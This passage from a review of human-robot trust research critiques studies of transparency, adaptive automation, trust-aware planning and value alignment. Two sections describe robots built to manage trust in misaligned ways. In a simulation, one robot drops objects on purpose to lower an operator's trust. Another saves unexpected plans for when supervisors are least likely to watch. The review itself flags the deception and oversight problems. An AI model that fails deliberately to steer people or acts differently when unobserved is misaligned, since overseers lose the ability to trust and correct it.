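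She then grouped the studies by how many types of information the display added. One comparison covered studies that added a single type, such as those testing a plan with reasons against the same plan without them. Studies that added two types, or more than two, went into separate comparisons. This grouping makes each average easier to interpret but leaves fewer studies in it. The pooled result she presents includes ten studies.

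| Review | Studies | Basis for comparing them | Outcomes | Conclusion on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | Performance, workload, trust and situation awareness | Transparency has benefits |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 pooled, from 46 eligible | Amount of information added | Task performance | No average benefit established |

*Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* limits its conclusion to studies comparable to the ten it summarizes. Failing to establish a benefit does not show that there is none, and the number of studies alone could explain the disagreement.

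Two reviewers can both interpret their evidence correctly and still disagree about whether transparency improves performance, because one has more studies. Suppose, with invented figures, that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, that the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that each study compares two groups of 20 people. Ten such studies would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.62, which includes zero, so a careful reviewer could not claim a benefit. With 81 studies, the interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.41, and the reviewer could claim one.

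The studies may also differ in what they compare. Going from a bare recommendation to a display with reasons, predictions and uncertainty is a bigger change than adding just one of these, and may have a bigger effect. Rajabiyazdi separates the two cases. If a review averages them, its result depends partly on how many studies tested the bigger change.

Transparency can also do harm in some systems even when its average effect is positive. In the invented example, it would make performance worse in about 23% of systems. Rajabiyazdi therefore recommends a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new system. A designer building one robot needs this range more than the average, because the effect of that robot's display may differ from the average.

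Ten studies are too few for predicting which displays will help. When Rajabiyazdi sorted them by the number of tasks participants had, two studies involved one task, two involved two, and six involved several. When she sorted them by the skill required, eight fell in the middle category and one at each end. She had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, and some experiments had not reported their results in a form she could use.

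The evidence supports showing operators an agent's reasons when they have to judge its advice, but not a general rule that more information improves performance. Rajabiyazdi is more sceptical and finds little evidence that transparency works as a general design principle.

### Machines that change the division of work

A newer meta-analysis by Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which the system or the operator can change who does what during a task. For example, software might start identifying targets when the operator has too many aircraft to supervise, and hand the job back when the workload drops.

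Compared with manual control or a fixed division of work, adaptive automation had these average effects, where a positive number is an improvement:

| Outcome | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than for the other outcomes |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

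The benefits seem to depend on what prompts the change. They were largest for systems that responded to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, followed by systems that responded to events. Systems that responded to a drop in the operator's performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Johnson suggests that people may get frustrated when a machine takes over after a small error they could have corrected themselves.

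These results are somewhat relevant to robots that choose their own goals, because both kinds of machine can surprise an operator by changing what they do. In one study, people came to distrust automation that changed modes too often or without a clear reason. But a system that takes over target identification is still pursuing the operator's goal, so the results can't show how an operator would respond if the system replaced that goal with another.

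Johnson also concludes that transparency makes adaptive automation more successful. Johnson graded each system's transparency as low, moderate or high, but mostly describes the pattern instead of estimating the size of the effect. Transparent systems may also have been better designed in other ways, so comparing them with opaque ones doesn't isolate the effect of transparency.

The figure for trust is also hard to interpret because it combines questionnaires about trust with measures of whether people relied on the system appropriately. When a study had several measures and no obvious main one, Johnson averaged them. If a system lowered trust but made reliance more appropriate, the two results could cancel out, and the study would seem to show no change.

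### What pooling cannot repair

Pooling small studies makes the average more precise, but it doesn't correct for unpublished results. The RoboLeader experiments had 20 people per display. Groups of that size give an experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect is about 0.9 or more, which is larger than any of the pooled effects above.

A difference between two such groups must reach about 0.64 to count as statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3 and journals published only significant improvements, every published study would report at least twice the true effect. A meta-analysis of those studies would give a precise but badly exaggerated average. Reviewers can look for signs of missing studies, but these checks work poorly with only ten studies.

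Including more students in the average doesn't make it more informative about experienced operators. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine learning system. Explaining the system's conclusions did not measurably improve their reliance, trust, performance or workload. An experienced maintenance engineer might have noticed when an explanation made no sense, or might have ignored it because the answer was already obvious. The students' average results can't show which is more likely.

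Participants in laboratory studies also have little to lose. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that researchers often overlook vulnerability, even though many definitions of trust depend on it.

The averages are harder to interpret because studies define levels of transparency differently. In the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, the level after the one that shows an agent's reasons could add predictions, uncertainty or the age of a report. These help the operator in different ways, so an average of their effects doesn't describe the effect of any one of them.

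Most reviews of trust also count every increase as a positive effect, whether or not it was warranted. Hancock and colleagues suggest that better robot design could correct poorly calibrated trust. But nearly all of their data come from people who rated their trust once, after working with the robot, and such ratings can't show whether that trust was well calibrated. In *Trust in AI* (2021), a talk on a related meta-analysis, Hancock warned that designers could use its model to increase trust even in malevolent systems.

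This scoring can mislead. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the short reason that sharply reduced misuse also came with slightly lower average trust, so it would count as harmful in a meta-analysis of trust. Reviewers could avoid this problem by pooling how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, but only two of the five studies in Bhaskara's review fully reported both.

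## Experiments with robots that choose actions to manage trust

Most of the studies pooled in reviews vary a robot or its display and measure how people respond. A robot can also consider its operator's trust when deciding what to do next, which researchers call trust-aware planning. The operator's goal stays the same in all the experiments below. The robot chooses only the order of its actions, its route, or whether to ask for help, so the results provide little evidence about robots that choose their own goals.

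The trust-aware robots usually outscored the robots the researchers compared them with. However, a simple fixed rule might often have done as well, and in the best-known experiments trusting the robot was always the right choice.

### How the table-clearing robot plans

Min Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built the planner for the table-clearing arm and extended the work in a 2020 journal version. The arm and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm reaches for one object at a time, and the person either stays put or steps in and picks up the object. The team earns these points:

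| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers learned how trust changes by collecting trust ratings from people who watched online videos of the arm. The 2018 version used data from 76 people. Trust rose when the person did not intervene and the arm succeeded, and it stayed level or fell slightly when the person intervened. The journal version added failures, which lowered trust most in people who had trusted the arm most.

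The planner also needs to predict what the person will do. It uses this rule:

probability of staying put = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

Here b is the probability the person assigns to the arm succeeding with the object. S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The person's belief depends on trust, and the researchers fitted this relationship separately for each object.

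Someone who gives the arm a 75% chance with the glass gets 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0, and S(0) is 50%, so they stay put half the time. If their belief rises to 90%, the sum is 1.8 and they stay put about 86% of the time. The same rule gives these probabilities for all three objects:

| Belief that the arm will succeed | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
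| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The arm moves the bottles first because a change in the person's belief greatly affects the points it can expect from the glass, but barely affects those from a bottle. Suppose a person starts out 75% confident that the arm will move the glass successfully, and is 90% confident after watching it move everything else. An arm that never drops anything would earn an average of 1.5 points by taking the glass first and about 2.6 by taking it last. The planner counts each later step for 1% less, which lowers the 2.6 only to about 2.5.

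The rule fits the bottles less well. Under the rule, even someone certain that the arm would succeed with a bottle would stop it 27% of the time, because the sum can never exceed 1. But in the later experiments, people let the arm take the bottles even when they had little trust in it.

### Two experiments with the arm

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with a "myopic" one that treated people's beliefs as fixed. The trust-aware arm started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The myopic arm took the glass first, then the can and the bottles. Neither arm received people's answers to the trust questionnaire.

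In the first experiment, people online watched videos of the arm and chose whether to intervene. In the second, people worked beside a real arm. The effect sizes below are calculated from the reported F statistics, which compare the difference between groups with the variation within them.

| | Online | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trust-aware arm | 101 | 10 |
| People with the myopic arm | 100 | 10 |
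| Test of the difference in team score | F(1, 199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1, 18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size (d) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The trust-aware arm led to higher scores in both experiments. The effect was larger with the real arm, but that estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5. The reductions are relative to the myopic arm, so with ten people in each group, the 71% reduction for the glass must mean that 7 people stepped in with the myopic arm and 2 with the trust-aware one. That difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test), but the difference in total score is much less likely to be.

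### Did modelling trust make the difference?

The arm never failed in either experiment, so every intervention lost points and any method of discouraging interventions would have raised the score. The experiments therefore tested whether the arm could reduce disuse, but not whether it would also increase misuse. Moving bottles also reveals little about how well an arm handles glass, so an arm that usually dropped glasses could have earned the same trust with the same bottles.

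Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones. Some people let the myopic arm take the glass first, and their trust rose sharply when it succeeded, which offset the effect on the group's average of those who stepped in. The trust-aware arm therefore seems to have scored better because it reached for the glass at a better time, not because people trusted it more overall.

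A simpler robot might have matched the one that modelled trust. Neither experiment included an arm that always started with the safest objects, which an engineer could program without any model of trust. The myopic arm was also a weak comparison. If people's beliefs never change, every order earns the same points on average, and only the 1% discount per step favours taking the glass first. Its designers could have had it start with the bottles and barely lowered the reward it calculated. The experiments show that order matters, but not whether estimating each person's trust improves on a good fixed order.

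The evidence for including trust in the model of people's choices is also weaker than it first appears. The version with trust fitted the data better than the version without it, with log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40 (a value closer to zero means a better fit). But it has two adjustable numbers for each object instead of one, plus another for the noise in the trust ratings, and extra numbers nearly always improve the fit. A standard test that allows for them gives a p-value between about 0.11 and 0.19, depending on whether the noise term counts, so the improvement could be due to chance. This calculation is rough because the researchers fitted the models with Bayesian methods. In the later experiments, people did step in less as their trust rose, particularly with the glass, which supports the general idea that trust affects their choices.

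### A robot that fails on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated an arm that drops the glass 9 times in 10. Letting it try earns the team an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the person should step in. The planner had the arm reach for the glass first, before a run of successes could make the person too trusting.

Next they let the arm fail deliberately with any object and cut the points for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The planner now had the arm start with the can to test how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, the planner inferred that trust was already low, and the arm did not fail on purpose. If the person did not step in, the arm deliberately failed with the bottles to lower the person's trust before reaching for the glass.

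Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The result supports the idea that a robot that always tries to raise trust can hurt its team. The difference is statistically significant (F(1, 19998) = 18.04), but with this many runs even a tiny difference would be, and the effect size is only about 0.06. The team would gain the same 0.29 points by preventing one attempt at the glass in every 27 runs.

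It is also unclear how much of that gap came from deliberate failure. The trust-maximising arm reached for the glass first, partly because people were most likely to step in then, and partly because a failure lowers trust less when trust is low. An arm that also reached for the glass first, but never failed deliberately, might score about as well. The researchers did not report a score for a performance-maximising arm that could not fail on purpose.

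Cutting the value of the bottles made deliberate failure much more attractive. At the lower value, the robot loses at most 0.9 points by failing with three bottles, so failing is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in for the glass. At the original value, the robot would lose up to 3 points, and that probability would have to rise by 38 percentage points.

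### Is deliberate failure acceptable?

The best argument for deliberate failure is that it can cause much less harm than it prevents. Nothing breaks when the arm drops a sealed bottle, and the person may then step in to save the glass. Seeing the arm fail might also convince someone who had learned to ignore warnings.

But it also makes the person needlessly cautious about the bottles, which the arm can handle perfectly well, along with the glass, where caution is justified. On the next table, the person might refuse to let the arm touch a bottle. The model doesn't account for this drawback because it represents trust as a single number, a simplification that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

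The tactic also depends on people not expecting the arm to deceive them, which the model assumes. Someone who found out that the arm had failed on purpose could reasonably doubt its other failures and its successes too. They would then have less reason to learn from what the arm does, which the planner relies on them to do. Outside a simulation, dropping a heavy object on purpose could also injure someone who never agreed to the risk.

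The arm could avoid most of these problems by telling the person that it usually drops wine glasses and asking them to take this one. If the person believed the warning, their estimate of the arm's chance of success would fall to 10%, and by the staying-put rule they would almost never let it try. The arm could then move the bottles properly. With the person handling the glass, the team couldn't lose points on it, and the average score would be above zero instead of −1.36.

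The warning wouldn't have to work on everyone. If one person in five ignored it, the team would lose about 1.6 points on the glass on average, but could gain up to 2.9 from the can and bottles. The arm would need to predict that it was likely to drop the glass, but it needs the same prediction to decide when to fail on purpose. Deliberate failure would therefore be useful mainly when a warning couldn't reach the person or wouldn't persuade them. Chen and colleagues did not compare deliberate failure with a warning or test it on people.

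### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also hand over a task it might fail. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tried to collect it or asked its supervisor to do so with a joystick. If the robot tried, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt and take over. The team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if the robot asked for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupted and −4 if the robot failed.

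The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had an obstacle in front of them. Because the robot sometimes failed, the supervisor sometimes had a good reason to step in, which makes this experiment more realistic than the table-clearing one.

The researchers first collected data from 39 college students, who supervised a robot that asked for help at random. They dropped six students for reasons such as checking their phones, and used data from the other 33 to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. Supervisors with high trust let the robot try hard objects 94% of the time, compared with 43% for those with low trust. Both groups nearly always let it try easy objects.

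The planner then computed a policy in which the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones unless it estimates that the probability of high trust is above about 73%.

Considering a single object gives nearly the same threshold. If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, the team earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking for help always earns 1 point, so trying is better only if the supervisor lets the robot continue more than 80% of the time. With the figures above, that requires a 73% probability of high trust. The robot therefore seems to ask mainly because the supervisor would probably interrupt if it tried, and planning ahead to build trust seems to add little.

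In a second experiment, 18 people each worked with both this robot and one that ignored trust and never asked for help. They collected 20 easy and 20 hard objects with each:

| | Never asks for help | Asks when trust seems low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median team score | 69 | 84 | 0.0007 |
| Mean trust afterwards | 44.9 | 50.7 | 0.034 |

Luck probably exaggerated the difference in scores. Even if nobody interrupted, the robot's success rates would give an average of about 81 points, so a median of 84 is suspiciously high. The robot that never asked should have averaged about 76 but had a median of 69. A single failure in place of a success lowers a score by 7 points, so chance can easily move scores this much. The real advantage is probably closer to 5 points than 15, unless supervisors were good at spotting which attempts would fail.

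The comparison also leaves out a robot that always asks for help with hard objects. The researchers estimated that this robot would earn 1 point per hard object and that a robot that never asks would earn 1.02, so they used the robot that never asks as their baseline. A robot that always asks needs no estimate of trust, so including it would show whether estimating trust is worthwhile.

The increase in trust is encouraging, but the questionnaire may account for part of it. Participants answered the 14-item version of Schaefer's scale. Three of its items are about communication, and a robot could score higher on them by asking for help. If only those three items changed, each would have to rise by about 27 points to produce the whole increase, so they probably account for only part of it.

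### Does asking for help build trust?

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that a robot can repair trust by asking for help with a hard object, because asking makes it seem careful. In their model, such a request moves a supervisor from low to high trust 13% of the time, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The estimate for a success with a hard object is much larger, at 64%, with a standard error of 27 points.

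In the same model, success with an easy object never restores trust. If this were also true of table clearing, moving bottles would not increase a doubtful partner's trust. But the two tasks may differ. These supervisors knew in advance that the robot could tell easy objects from hard ones, so they would learn little from a success they already expected.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted a different model in a similar experiment and reached a different result, with easy and hard successes having almost the same effect. They asked 11 students to supervise the robot while also keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. The students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each object. In this model, the next level of trust is 0.92 times the old one plus a constant that depends on what happened:

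| What happened | Constant | Change if trust was 5 | Change if trust was 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded with an easy object | 0.76 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| Robot succeeded with a hard object | 0.78 | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| Robot asked for help with a hard object | 0.52 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Robot failed with a hard object | −0.43 | −0.83 | −0.99 |
| Supervisor interrupted | −0.12 | −0.52 | −0.68 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava interpret the positive constant for asking as a sign that asking increases trust. But in this model trust also loses 8% of its value each time, so asking raises trust only when trust is below 6.5. The students' average ratings were mostly between 6 and 7.4, and at that level asking made little difference. Asking did avoid the drop in trust that followed a failure or an interruption, which may be its main benefit.

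The second task also makes it harder to judge trust from interruptions. Supervisors interrupted 9.5% of the time here, compared with 17.3% in the group's earlier work without a second task. The researchers suggest that the students' attention was divided. A robot that treated fewer interruptions as evidence of trust could overestimate the trust of a busy operator who wasn't watching. Their planner therefore tracks both trust and how well the person is doing at the other task. If the person is tracking the ball badly, which usually means they are watching the robot, the robot asks for help with a hard object. If the person is tracking the ball well, the robot asks only when trust is low.

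Only five people tested this planner. Their median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and they interrupted 16 times instead of 23. The researchers report no significance test, and the gap in scores is barely larger than the difference between succeeding and failing with one object.

### Earning trust and then taking the shorter route

A robot may also know something its supervisor doesn't, so that its best plan looks like a mistake. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a robot that has to choose between two plans. The expected plan makes sense to the supervisor but may be slow or inefficient. The efficient plan may surprise the supervisor, who could stop the robot. The robot follows the expected plan while trust is low, and switches to the efficient one once trust is high enough that the supervisor probably isn't watching.

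The model has four levels of trust. Trust rises one level after an expected plan. After a surprising plan, it rises if the supervisor wasn't watching, because they see only that the robot reached its goal. If they were watching, it may stay the same or fall, depending on how strange the plan looked. In a simulated Mars mission, a robot using this model had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for one that always followed the expected plan.

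The researchers also tested the approach on people. They recruited 79 participants, mostly engineering and computer science students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants either watched the robot and could stop it, or labelled images for extra points. Their map of the building differed from the robot's, so its efficient route looked wrong to them. After each round they rated their trust, which determined the robot's next task:

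| Participant's trust | Cost of the expected plan | Cost of the efficient plan |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 17 | 8 |
| Highest | 500 | 19 |

The trust-aware robot used the expected plan at the two lower levels and the efficient plan at the two higher ones. By the last round, trust in it reached 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between plans at random and 0.39 for one that always used the efficient plan. Both differences from the trust-aware robot were statistically significant. This is good evidence that behaving as people expect helps a robot gain their trust.

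The evidence about performance is much weaker. The trust-aware robot's total cost averaged 156, including the time people spent watching, compared with 3,170 for the robot that always followed the expected plan. But nearly all of this difference came from one task. Six rounds at the highest level of trust would add 3,000 to the second robot's total, so it did worse the more people trusted it. Without that task, the two robots' plan costs could have differed by no more than about 90 over ten rounds.

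Zahedi and Sreedharan don't report a test comparing costs with those of the robot that always used the efficient plan, which would show whether earning trust first is worth the added cost. The statistics they report are also hard to reconcile. The standard deviation for the costly robot, 4,045, is larger than ten rounds at these costs could produce. The reported t-value of 9.63 is about three times what the printed averages and standard deviations would give if each participant counted once.

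They also excluded everyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of its behaviour. Judging from the reported effect sizes, only about 52 of the 79 participants remained, including about 10 of the 18 who worked with the robot that always followed the expected plan. People who trust a robot watch it less, so this rule probably removed many of the most trusting participants, and it may have affected some groups more than others.

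The approach also raises a problem of oversight. Participants watched the robot about 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and about 23% at the highest. The robot saves its surprising behaviour for when people are less likely to see it. This is harmless if the robot's map is right, as the model assumes, but if the map is wrong, the robot will make its most unusual mistakes when the fewest people are watching. To address this, the researchers suggest adding a large penalty for unobserved failures, so that the robot won't seek complete trust when it might be wrong.

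A robot could often avoid having to choose between the two plans by sharing information. In the fourth task, the robot could have shown people what made the expected route so much worse, and saved 481 points without surprising them. The framework allows a robot to explain a plan until it makes sense to the supervisor, but participants in the experiment received no such explanations.

### Keeping trust sufficient

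If the highest possible trust is not always best, a robot could aim for enough trust to do the job. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, call this satisficing trust. They have in mind dangerous missions such as search and rescue, where the trust a team needs can change from minute to minute. For example, a team might leave a slow rover to map an empty building by itself, but take closer control of an unreliable drone near civilians.

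In their framework, software continuously estimates trust from signs such as how often people delegate to the robot, override it or watch it closely. If trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining itself. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, the robot can lower it by warning people about its limitations at the right time, which is an honest alternative to dropping bottles. The team can also reduce the trust it needs by giving a person more control. Webb and Hunt think this option is essential for moral decisions, because they want people to stay responsible for keeping the robot's goals in line with human values.

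An operator's trust can be high enough for cooperation without being accurate. For example, an operator might trust a drone enough to let it fly near civilians when that trust isn't warranted, and a system that checked only for cooperation would not detect the problem. The framework includes ways to lower trust in such cases, but they work only if the robot or the team can recognise when a task is beyond the robot's abilities.

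Webb and Hunt haven't tested the framework as a whole. The closest existing test of one part of it used the assistance-seeking robot, which hands control to the supervisor when trust seems too low for a hard object. The evidence on repairing trust is mixed. In a 2022 review they cite, apologies worked better soon after a mistake, explanations worked less well after serious mistakes, and no method was clearly best.

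The group's evidence comes mainly from an experiment in which 22 participants each searched a large room with two robots. The researchers tracked participants' movements and cut off communication partway through. One participant said of the lost connection, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." People whose trust changed more favourably tended to move more in step with the robot they used most, so the group proposes that robots could estimate trust from movement without interrupting anyone.

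But a correlation among 22 people can't show that movement reveals trust. Losing contact with a robot could both lower trust and make coordination harder, even if neither change caused the other. A robot that judged trust from movement might then try to repair a person's trust when the problem was lost radio contact. Webb and Hunt accept that their proposed measures of trust need more research.

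## Experiments on whether the robot's aims match the operator's

The arm in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiments had the same aim as its human partner. Other researchers have varied the robot's aims, such as how much weight it gives to safety over speed or how willing it is to take risks. Someone else still set the robots' missions, so these experiments test the choice of weights rather than the choice of goals. But of the experiments with people, they come closest to testing a robot's choice of goals, because the operator can object to the robot's aims as well as doubt its ability.

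### How a robot infers the operator's weights

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 54 students in total. Value alignment here means how closely the robot's weights for competing aims match the operator's. The task follows the reconnaissance mission that Guo and colleagues simulated and uses the same type of Beta trust model.

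In each mission, the participant took a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town, some of which hid gunmen. A drone reported the chance of a threat at each site. The robot then recommended either sending in an armoured vehicle for protection or going in without it. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. Participants knew that both health and time counted, but decided for themselves how much each mattered.

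Two sensible people can therefore need opposite advice about the same site. Suppose the chance of a threat is 60%, and that an injury and a delay each cost 10 points before weighting, as in a simulation that the same group describes in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024):

| Weight on health | Weight on time | Expected loss without the vehicle | Loss with the vehicle | Better choice |
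|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.2 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Send the vehicle |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Go in without it |

The robot can't observe these weights, so it infers them from what the person does. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out which rewards would explain the person's actions, whereas planning normally works out the best actions for known rewards. The Bayesian version gives each possible weight a probability and updates these probabilities after every choice the person makes.

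Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to health weights of 0.7 and 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.6, so it advises going in without the vehicle. As in Guo and colleagues' disuse model, people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise, they usually pick the option with the lower expected loss. If trust is 0.5, a person with a weight of 0.7 overrides this advice about 38% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0.5 about 6%. One override raises the probability of the higher weight from 50% to 87%. The robot's estimate rises to 0.67, and it would recommend the vehicle at the next site with the same threat.

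If the person follows the advice instead, the probability of the higher weight falls only to 40%. With a trust of 0.9, it would fall only to 48%, because someone who trusts the robot that much would probably follow its advice whatever their weights. The robot therefore learns least from operators who defer to it most, and may go on giving them advice based on the wrong weights.

### Three ways to use the operator's weights

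Each participant completed one mission with each of three versions of the robot, in varying order:

- The first assumed that the participant shared its weights.
- The second learned the participant's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but based its advice on its own weights.
- The third learned the participant's weights and adopted them as its own.

In one experiment, 30 people worked with robots that started with a good estimate of people's weights, based on data from earlier participants. In the other, 24 people worked with robots that started by treating every weight as equally likely.

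| | Assumes shared weights | Learns weights, keeps its own | Adopts the operator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
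| **No starting estimate (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Intention to rely on the robot | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the robot started with a good estimate, adopting the operator's weights brought no clear benefit. Neither trust (p = 0.74) nor performance (p = 0.14) differed significantly between the versions. People were less willing to rely on the robot that adopted their weights than on the one that never learned (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the first robot's small adjustments made it seem less predictable, but one significant result among so many measures could also be due to chance.

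When the robot had no starting estimate, adopting the operator's weights raised trust. By the end of the mission, average trust in the robot that adopted them was 0.64, compared with 0.33 and 0.35 for the other two (p ≤ 0.001 for both comparisons). With this robot, participants also felt they performed better and reported less frustration. Learning the operator's weights without adopting them made almost no difference to trust, so the benefit came from the change in advice.

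Average trust in the robot that never learned was 0.73 in one experiment and 0.42 in the other. This robot used fixed weights instead of an estimate of the participant's weights, so its weights were presumably closer to the participants' in the experiment where trust was higher. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants, but people seem to have trusted a robot with good fixed weights at least as much as one that learned from scratch, for which average trust reached 0.65. A designer who can set good weights using data on similar operators may not need a robot that learns.

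Asking operators for their priorities might work as well. Participants set a slider before each mission to show how much they valued health relative to time, and the researchers used these settings to score performance. A robot could have used the same settings to choose its advice, but neither experiment included such a robot.

### More trust without a clear gain in performance

An increase in trust is poor evidence that the team is doing better. In the second experiment, trust at the end of the mission rose by about one standard deviation. Team performance rose by only 5.7 points compared with the robot that never learned, about a third of a standard deviation, and the differences in performance between the three robots were not significant. The trust motivator proposed for M-ARTUE would still rate this result as a great success, because it measures trust.

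Bhat and colleagues conclude that objective performance stayed the same, but the experiment was too small to establish that. If each person's scores on two missions correlate at about 0.5, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 13 points. In the experiment with a good starting estimate, the same calculation gives −13 to 2. In either experiment, the team could have gained or lost a useful amount.

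Trust may have had little effect on performance because, as Bhat and colleagues suggest, participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made similar choices whichever robot advised them. The number of choices that matched the advice rose from 28 to 36 because the robot came to agree with the participants. A researcher who counted these matches as reliance would wrongly conclude that participants had become more willing to follow the robot.

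The scoring also meant that the weights on health and time had little effect on the best choice. Each mission lasted up to 25 minutes, so deploying the vehicle used 1% of the time. If health started at 100 points, someone who weighted health and time equally should have deployed the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat was above 20%. The threshold is about 9% for a health weight of 0.7 and about 47% for a weight of 0.3. Operators with any of these three weights should therefore deploy the vehicle at a site with a 60% chance of a threat.

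Higher trust could still help a team when the robot has important information the operator lacks. Lower workload and frustration are also worth having on a long mission, even if the score doesn't change. But a robot that earns trust by agreeing with its operator won't improve decisions the operator would have made anyway.

Performance can also improve without an increase in trust. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while also classifying objects. A learned policy for when to alert them improved performance and reduced workload, but their trust did not differ significantly from that in the other conditions. Participants said the alerts helped most when they were focused on the classification task. A robot that chose its behaviour based on how it affected trust could have missed this improvement.

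### When a mismatch lowers trust

Bhat and colleagues' simulation suggests that a mismatch between the robot's aims and the operator's matters mainly when the risk is high. They varied the weights that the robot and a simulated operator gave to their goals, and compared missions with a 30% and a 70% chance of a threat at each site. Trust fell furthest when a cautious operator worked with a risk-taking robot in the more dangerous mission. At low risk, even a badly matched robot could keep the operator's trust.

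This result depends on how the simulated operator judges advice. After each site, the operator checks whether the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative would have. If a robot always advises going in without the vehicle, a cautious operator approves of about 7 recommendations in 10 when threats are rare and 3 in 10 when they are common. The robot's weights are equally wrong in both missions, but the operator is less likely to notice when threats are rare.

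A robot whose aims match the operator's can lose trust for the same reason, as good advice could under Guo and colleagues' rules. When robot and operator were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low, because the robot's warnings looked unnecessary whenever a site turned out to be empty.

The simulation's design also favors adaptation. Bhat and colleagues compared a robot that adopted the operator's weights with one that weighted health and time equally. Under the penalties they used, the second robot never has a reason to recommend the vehicle, even if a threat is almost certain. A cautious operator should distrust such a robot, so the results don't show how adaptation would compare with a sensible default.

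The user study that accompanies this simulation adds little independent support, because it has the same 24 participants and results as the experiment without a starting estimate. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* compares the same three strategies and comes from the same research group. These papers are therefore one line of evidence, based on students at one university.

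Another experiment suggests that the robot's attitude to risk doesn't have to match the operator's exactly. *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment* (Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues, 2020) studied robots that make risky decisions while a person operates them remotely in a hazardous environment. It found no significant difference in trust between a risk-averse robot, a risk-neutral one and one that approached risk as people do. Bridgwater and colleagues' only advice to engineers is to avoid a risk-seeking robot.

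### Trust and the decision to delegate

In Bhat and colleagues' experiments, the robot gave advice and the participant acted. Operators may care more about a robot's aims when they hand over a task completely. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues tested this with 400 people online.

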